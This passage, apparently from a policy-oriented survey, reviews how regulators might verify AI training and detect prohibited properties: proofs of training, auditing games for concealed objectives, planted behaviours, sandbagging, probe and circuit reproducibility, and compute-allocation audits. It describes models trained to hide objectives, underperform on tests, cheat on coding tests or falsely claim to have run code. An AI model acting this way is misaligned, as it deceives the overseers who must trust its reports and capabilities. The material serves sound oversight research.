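In the practical version, a disguised program on the developer's own computers signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for their main purpose, making academic research more trustworthy, but a rival government would have much stronger reasons to break the program and more resources to do it.

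In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before it learns which training steps the auditor will repeat. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same numbers every time. Exact matches mean the auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences, which a forger could exploit.

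They also tried to save time by focusing audits on steps where the developer's own records looked unusual. They calculated how many steps an auditor would have to choose for at least a 90% chance of including a false one, then timed audits of that size on an honest training run. Two audits sized to catch changes to the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, took 49% and 67% less time than audits that chose steps at random. But skipped steps usually left the records looking normal, and one audit sized to catch them took 38% longer. A developer that knew the selection rule could also try to make its violations look normal.

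*SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) describe similar systems that repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that the auditor train its own copy of the model alongside the developer and compare the two at each step, which could expose a hidden backdoor before training ends.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system of zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning that updates only a small share of the weights. Liu and Sharma consider these proofs too slow for most practical use. They cite one system that needs less than a second per update, but for a model with only 10 million parameters. The training procedure, which is often a trade secret, also stays public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

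Some systems called "proof of training" do not prove what data a developer used, so a regulator would need to check what each one certifies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, certifies how well a model performs on a test the auditor chooses, which is evidence about the finished model and not about its training history. According to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed for such a proof does not depend on the number of training steps, which is an advantage for long runs.

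*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rated proofs of training for treaty verification as still requiring research and development. *Training Witnesses* and *ReplayAudit* appeared later, but neither tested a model close to the size of the most advanced ones.

### What each approach needs

The table compares what an inspector would need besides the finished model's weights. "Left out" means the method could give good evidence that a developer did not use certain data.

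| Method | Earlier versions of the model | Data | Records from training | Could it show that data was left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | One, possibly a public ancestor | Any unrelated text | None | No |
| SELECT | The version before fine-tuning | A pool of candidate documents | Training method and number of steps | No |
| Membership inference | Usually none | The suspected record | None | No |
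| Choi and colleagues' protocol | Checkpoints from the whole run | The full declared dataset | Code, settings, seed and data order | Yes, except for small additions |
| *Training Witnesses* | The starting point | The declared dataset | Signed record of every step | Yes, for exact fragments, if the signing program is secure |

The protocols require much more from the developer. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the inspector sees the weights, data and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. Shavit suggests reducing the exposure by running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The inspector would receive only hashes and the result. After confirming that the declared dataset is genuine, the inspector would still have to search it for banned material.

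The developer also has to fix the seed or install the recording software before training begins. A regulator could require this for future models. For a model trained without such records, the regulator would have to rely on inspecting the weights, along with whatever documents and witnesses it could find.

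## Experiments on detecting prohibited behaviour and capabilities

Some rules forbid a property of the model itself, such as a concealed objective or the ability to help make a weapon. The weights determine whether a model has such a property, although some backdoors are impossible to find with any efficient method.

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well inspectors find properties hidden in a model. The team that hid the property knows what it is, so it can score the other team's findings.

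### A model with a concealed objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

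Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The teams' methods included examining sparse-autoencoder features (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). But four attempts on one model provide little evidence of how much each method contributed, and people who know the objective cannot repeat the test.

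AI agents can start afresh each time they play the game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents replayed it with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning.

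Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model. A regulator could search the training data only if the developer provided it.

*Diff Mining* presents a form of model diffing that compares how strongly the earlier and later models favour each possible next token. Applied to the Anthropic model, the method picked out "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in one of the false beliefs) and "AI", the theme that linked all 52.

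### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a stronger method on half of them.

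The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told that each model it investigated had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. This tool had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, these techniques did no better than chat.

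None of the five internal tools did as well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest. The model then often reported faults it did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

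Internal evidence sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see sparse-autoencoder features. But two of the prompting-based tools succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on coding tests. The features pointed to competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

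These success rates would overstate the agent's usefulness to a regulator, who could not make ten different accusations against a developer and count it as a success if one was true. Every model in AuditBench also had something to find, so the study did not measure how often the agent would report a violation by a compliant developer.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities during a test. If a law prohibited a capability, a sandbagging model could have that capability and still pass the official evaluation.

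In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their real ability on certain tests. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

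A blue team of similar size had the weights of all five models and the transcripts of their tests. It did not know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. It could compare each model with a small model it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers.

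The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging. A classification counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
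| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it suspected every benign model and recommended only Cedar for use. Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

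Most of these mistakes came from studying behaviour. Cedar imitated the errors of a weaker model, so its transcripts looked like genuine failures. The team expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagger's scores sharply, but benign models often improved as much or more, even with irrelevant prompts. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of that apparent size.

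The probes did better on Cedar. The team had built them by recording each model's activations after telling it to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team could not be sure what the probes were detecting and gave them little weight. Double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Later analysis showed that the probes could not have caught Oak sandbagging, because its scores were no higher when it did.

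*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar findings from other work: probe results vary from model to model, and probes built for one type of deception often miss other types.

Further training worked best. Cedar's scores rose sharply across the tests after the team trained it on a single correct answer. The team ran out of time to train Oak in the same way on the hacking challenges, but later analysis found that doing so would have raised its score on them by 35 percentage points. However, training also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

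A regulator enforcing a limit on capabilities might not need that proof. If the limit covered what a model could do after light training, the higher score would be enough to show a breach. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in these models, which were deliberately made to sandbag, than in a model that came to sandbag in some other way.

Violations are much easier to find when nobody has tried to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage. A researcher studied the behaviour of these models and two benign ones without knowing which were which, using transcripts that an AI agent had collected. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries had exposed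 only one saboteur, and the researcher found the others by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

### What internal access adds

A tool that examines a model's internals may seem useful even when the inspector could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed an experiment to separate what such tools add from what asking reveals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the attributes. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

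An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some runs it also received the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much such a tool can help:

improvement in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the agent knows from the earlier decisions and the explanation. If an honest explanation has revealed the whole rule, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

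In the experiment, when models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. An inspector would be most interested in models that give false explanations. With these, a gradient-based tool, which estimates how much each attribute affects the decision, raised the agent's accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

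Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar pattern with models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. Methods that used the models' internals helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the most effective methods needed no internal access. One of them started the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and let the model continue.

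### Using further training as a test

A method published in November 2026 looks for hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a small share of its adjustable weights. They then calculate

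R = (behaviour score after training a small share) ÷ (behaviour score after training all of them)

If the model already behaves this way in some hidden context, training a small share should be almost enough, and R should be close to 1. If the behaviour is new to the model, R should be much lower.

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One of them left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from five controls that never misbehaved, but limited training at 5% distinguished each model from its control.

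The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes falsely reports having run code. Other researchers had discovered this through a large automated search for prompts. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

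To use this method, an inspector has to suspect a particular behaviour, write examples of it and find a suitable control. The difference disappears if the share of weights is too large or too small. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Nobody yet knows how often the method would wrongly flag a compliant model.

### Planted properties and natural ones

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted the property by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. A prohibited property in a commercial model would more likely come from training on many subjects. It might be harder to find, because it would probably lack the out-of-place bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations.

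*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviours that had arisen naturally. In one example, Google's Gemma model was asked to explain a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts.

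Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. This held for two models and three families of predicting agent, including Claude Opus 4.8, so it was probably not because the agent was too weak. The tools usually revealed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In this experiment the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so there was no out-of-place concept for the agent to notice.

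This is only indirect evidence about enforcement. The agent explained behaviour it already knew about, whereas an inspector would often have to discover it. The experiment also excluded methods that change a model's activations and observe the effect.

Szablewski and colleagues examined the effect of training more directly. They used several methods to give small models the same three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using the oracle identified the right quirk 41% of the time on average. When they had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's development, which is more realistic, the figure was about 11%.

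Diluting the quirk with unrelated data had no consistent effect. The quirk became harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about equally hard in four. In the experiments with the Activation Difference Lens, by contrast, ordinary data reliably weakened the signal.

Planting a property in a model can also make the property harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, and that some tools work less well on damaged models. Some of the *Pando* models, for example, had learned only to answer yes or no, and gave no reasons when asked. That experiment's disappointing result may therefore be partly due to how the researchers trained the models.

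Szablewski and colleagues used models with about one billion parameters, which they consider probably too small for sophisticated deception. A large model could have a prohibited objective that affects its behaviour only in rare and complicated situations. Orgad and colleagues point out that findings from small models and simplified tasks may not carry over to realistic ones. Success rates from auditing games are therefore a poor guide to how often an inspector would find a real violation, and probably overestimate it.

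### Opening an investigation or imposing a penalty

Suppose that 1 model in 50 breaks a rule, and that a test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a regulator tests 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, are violators.

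This test would be useful for deciding where to investigate. The regulator could closely examine 67 models instead of 1,000, and those 67 would include 18 of the 20 violators. A flagged model would be about 13 times as likely to be a violator as one chosen at random. A request for records or a second inspection would be a tolerable burden on the 49 compliant developers who were flagged, as long as nobody treated the flag as a finding of guilt.

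The same test would be a poor basis for a fine or a ban, because nearly three quarters of the penalties would fall on developers who had complied. For 95% of flagged models to be violators, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 compliant models. To be 95% confident that the test was this accurate, the regulator would have to run it on about 3,000 compliant models without a false alarm. The UK game had three benign models, and the blue team wrongly suspected all of them in the first phase. The red team had designed that game to be difficult, so its false-alarm rate would not apply to ordinary models, but no auditing game has included anywhere near 3,000 compliant models.

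The 90% detection rate may not hold either, because a developer who knows the test may be able to train against it.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 violators and wrongly flag only two or three of the 49 compliant models. About 87% of the models that failed both tests would be violators. But one unusual feature of a model can mislead several tests at once, and some models look suspicious however an inspector examines them. Baobab was benign, but its transcripts, probe scores and improvement after training all suggested that it wasn't.

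## Tests of whether independent auditors reach the same finding

If a regulator fines a developer because of what an inspector found inside a model, the developer will probably hire its own expert to repeat the analysis. The fine will be hard to defend if that expert uses the same tools on the same model and reaches a different conclusion. Courts also have rules on when expert evidence is reliable enough to use.

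### Circuits as technical documentation

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuit analysis gives repeatable answers. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A developer could submit a circuit as its account of that logic, but Mahale argues that this account is useful only if a second analyst would submit a compatible one. The quoted wording does not require a circuit, so the argument applies only to developers that choose to submit one.

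Mahale used GPT-2 small and a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom left the café, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Ann". To find the circuit for this behaviour, an analyst scores the connections between the model's components and keeps the most important ones. Mahale varied seven choices that the analyst has to make:

- the formula for scoring connections;
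- the way to switch a connection off;
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations;
- the measure of how well a circuit performs;
- the performance a circuit must reach;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published work, and Mahale registered the plan before the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine statements about where the behaviour mainly arose (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involved (few, some or many).

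The measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that led to statement c. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that many components in the early layers were responsible. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible.

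Mahale would accept a statement for official documentation only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses supported it, and the loosest standard considered was 80%. Even the simplest version of the statement tested, which had only two possible answers, had the support of 72.9%.

Requiring analysts to make the same choice helped less than one might expect:

| What the two analyses had in common | Chance that they disagree |
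|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73% |
| Same random sample of prompts | 73% |
| Same way of switching connections off | 70% |
| Same performance measure | 59% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27% |

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. But even after controlling for size, more than a quarter of pairs disagreed about which layers were responsible. Circuits of the same size agreed more often than random sets of connections, so they contained some information about the model.

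The 73% figure does not estimate how often two professional auditors would disagree, because Mahale gave every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real auditors would probably favour a few popular ones. A third of the circuits also had only ten connections and got only about half the prompts right, so a careful auditor might have rejected them. But even analyses that produced circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections disagreed more than half the time. Mahale studied only one task on one small model, and had planned but not yet run a repeat on a second model.

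Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability in three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. When they changed only the sample of examples, the average overlap was 56%. When they changed the analysis settings on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, some circuits overlapped with the typical one by less than 10%. Results were less stable for the Llama models than for GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for auditing much larger models.

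### How two explanations can fit the same model

More data might reduce disagreement caused by small samples. It would not help if two incompatible explanations fitted the model equally well.

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. Two of the network's neurons take these values:

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
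|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One inspector counts neuron 1 as "on" when its value is at least 1, and neuron 2 as "on" only when its value is 3. The inspector concludes that neuron 1 detects when at least one input is 1, neuron 2 detects when both are, and the network outputs 1 when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. A second inspector swaps the two cut-offs and concludes that the neurons' roles are reversed. Both explanations predict the output correctly for all four inputs.

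Inspectors who disagree could try to settle the matter by changing one neuron's value and watching the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many explanations can still pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 places that passed every test in which they swapped internal values, including some for each algorithm.

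Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are larger and trained on many tasks, so these experiments do not show how many explanations a language model would have.

The ambiguity matters for some rules but not others. Both inspectors in the example agree that the network computes XOR, which is enough if the rule concerns what the model can do. If the rule prohibited a particular way of reaching a decision, the inspectors might disagree about whether the network violates it.

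### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" was D. The researchers used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others, all on the same task.

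The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare tokens generally helped with common tokens too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the method was picking different versions of one mechanism. If that were also true of Mahale's circuits, the analysts' disagreements would matter much less.

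Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same prompts right. On average, two circuits matched on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that each got 70% right would match on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

Both results could be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and changed the inputs, while Mahale also changed the method. Many of Mahale's circuits were weak, which would have lowered the agreement, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes at which the circuits got most prompts right.

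An auditor's finding might be easier to reproduce if the report described what a model computes without specifying which connections perform the computation. The report would also need to state how the auditor tested the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common, looser test that keeps extra connections could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Random seeds in sparse autoencoders

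Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close match in a second run. In a smaller one trained on Pythia 160M, 42% did.

Suppose an inspector found a feature that responded to viral gene sequences and cited it as evidence of banned training. The developer's expert could train another autoencoder on the same model and find no such feature. The inspector could not tell from a feature's label whether it was likely to reappear, because many features that appeared in only one autoencoder also had clear meanings.

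*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement than earlier work, using 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and only 10% reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, which suggests that the autoencoders had divided the same information in different ways. The smaller model and a less strict test of whether features matched may partly explain the higher agreement.

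Auditors could train several autoencoders and rely only on features that keep reappearing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the field should prioritize consistency, and they report a consistency score of 0.80 out of 1 for a suitable autoencoder design. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. A feature for a prohibited subject might also be rarely active, so an auditor who discarded unstable features could discard the evidence.

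### Reading a signal and correcting an error

Probes may be easier to repeat than circuits. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 medical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, recognised the hazard in only 65 of those 144. A probe on its activations scored 98.2% on AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes on other layers all scored at least 95%, so two auditors who chose different layers would have reported similar scores.

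The researchers then tried to use these internal signals to correct the model's errors while it was running. They found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazardous cases, but turning up the 20 strongest changed none of the model's hazard judgements. Their best method, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with correct answers, fixed only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and reversed 4 of the 65 correct detections.

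This failure is only weak evidence against detection, because a regulator can act on a reliable warning without being able to repair the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to people. The result also supports looking inside a model for abilities that its answers do not reveal. However, a regulator that ordered the developer to remove a dangerous behaviour would still need a method that worked, perhaps one involving further training.

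The gap between the probe and the model's answers may be smaller than it looks. The researchers searched the answers for keywords, and a better search raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than intended. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished doctor-written cases from real messages would score about 83%. Two auditors could repeat the test, get the same high score and both be wrong about what the probe detected.

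### Proposals for shared standards

Peer review does not always catch such problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had prevented direct comparison of their results.

Lan and colleagues want interpretability findings to remain open to review after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed replications and criticisms on a shared platform, and experts would use them to write guidelines. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that an auditor could see which other claims were in doubt if one of them failed. Early guidelines would include testing methods on random models and reporting cases where they fail. Medicine and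 biology already have comparable standards for judging and reporting evidence.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and say nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice. Their proposal is still a plan for developing standards, so a regulator could not yet adopt it as a standard.

Others have suggested more specific requirements:

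- Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest repeating a circuit analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets, and calling the circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%. They describe this threshold as tentative.
- Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varies how strictly the analyst discards connections and keeps only those that survive every setting. The resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the surviving connections combined, and changing their activations affected the model's answers more than changing randomly chosen ones. But this protects only against the settings the analyst tried.
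- *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if the examples used to find it change by no more than a set amount.
- Orgad and colleagues include working across different settings and seeds in their checklist for useful interpretability research.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

A regulator could also require every auditor to follow one protocol, with the software, settings and data fixed before the inspection. This would stop auditors from choosing whichever settings gave the answer they wanted. In Mahale's experiment, 48% of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones, so a developer could have found published methods to support either claim.

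Two auditors who run the same program on the same data with the same seed will normally agree, whether or not the answer is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many points in the brain without allowing for chance results. A second laboratory that applied the same analysis to the same scan would have reached the same false finding.

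In a similar case from Mahale's results, all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, so the analysts would have agreed completely. But random sets of the same size led to that statement too. Auditors could also reach agreement by making their statements vaguer or by excluding methods that gave a different answer. Mahale's proposal limits this by requiring them to publish the full set of reasonable methods and the program that produces the statements. The proposal measures agreement without requiring a regulator to decide which method is correct.

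*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an objective best answer exists once researchers specify the question, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. But they can make those choices in a way that favours a particular explanation. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

The paper also recommends running the same analysis on models where the suspected mechanism cannot exist, such as copies with random weights. If the real model scores higher than all 20 random copies, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This test can expose a method that finds patterns even in models that lack the mechanism, but it does not show that the auditor has interpreted a real pattern correctly.

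To test whether independent auditors reach the same finding, a regulator could run auditing games in which several teams apply the same protocol to the same mixture of compliant and non-compliant models. It could then measure how often the teams agreed and how often they were right.

If the regulator kept some test inputs secret, as Critch and Krueger advise, it could share them with the developer's expert after the inspection so that the expert could repeat the analysis. The regulator would then need new inputs for the next inspection.

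## Feasibility studies of compute-allocation rules

Two developers can spend very different shares of their computing power on safety and still produce identical models. A regulator enforcing a limit on capability research therefore has to check how the developer used its computing power. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, published a plan for doing this, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Under the plan, called VCAD, a developer would regularly report how it used its compute, and outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

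The group wants companies to slow AI development, so it has an interest in showing that limits on research are enforceable. Lifland describes the argument for VCAD with medium confidence.

### What an auditor would have to check

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks, confirming that the developer used the compute visible to the auditor as it claims and confirming that it is not using any other compute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, compute is better suited to this kind of check than most parts of AI development because auditors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it.

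Lifland wants the reports to cover small experiments as well as large training runs. If a law delayed only large runs, developers could keep improving their algorithms during the delay and apply all the improvements at once when it ended, causing a sudden burst of progress. Someone might also steal the improvements before they were used. Covering small experiments avoids both problems, but it gives the auditor many more jobs to classify.

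The same records would help enforce a waiting period like the one in California's SB 27, which would stop developers from using their newest models to automate AI research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal research job runs a restricted model. Lifland points out that staff could also get around the rule by using the version sold to customers, or another company's model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap on research compute as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Setting politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

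### Recording and counting the work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer would prepare its report, starting with a log of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. If an employee asks an agent to run a safety test and the agent launches a training run, an auditor should be able to trace the training run back to the employee's request.

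For customer use, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used in training. It also includes a transcript, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Without a transcript, the auditor would have to rely on the other entries.

The developer then converts its chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. The conversion ratio can considerably change research's share of the total. Suppose a company uses 60,000 H100s to serve customers and 20,000 newer chips for capability research. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 40,000 of 100,000 units, or 40%. If it counts as three, research takes 60,000 of 120,000 units, or 50%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a newer chip may be twice as fast on one task and three times as fast on another. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish the ratios they use.

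The developer also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Auditors would need evidence for this figure too, because a chip doing unlogged work would look idle in the developer's database.

### An example disclosure

Dean and Larsen made up an example of what a developer might publish. The table also shows the same made-up company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

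| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards (programs that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company's capabilities share falls from 66% to 20% after the change. Customer use counts towards this share when the developer trains on the exchanges, or on paraphrases of them, because that training can improve the next model.

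The blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The company in the example would have to cut its capabilities compute by more than three quarters. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to set up more lasting rules. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

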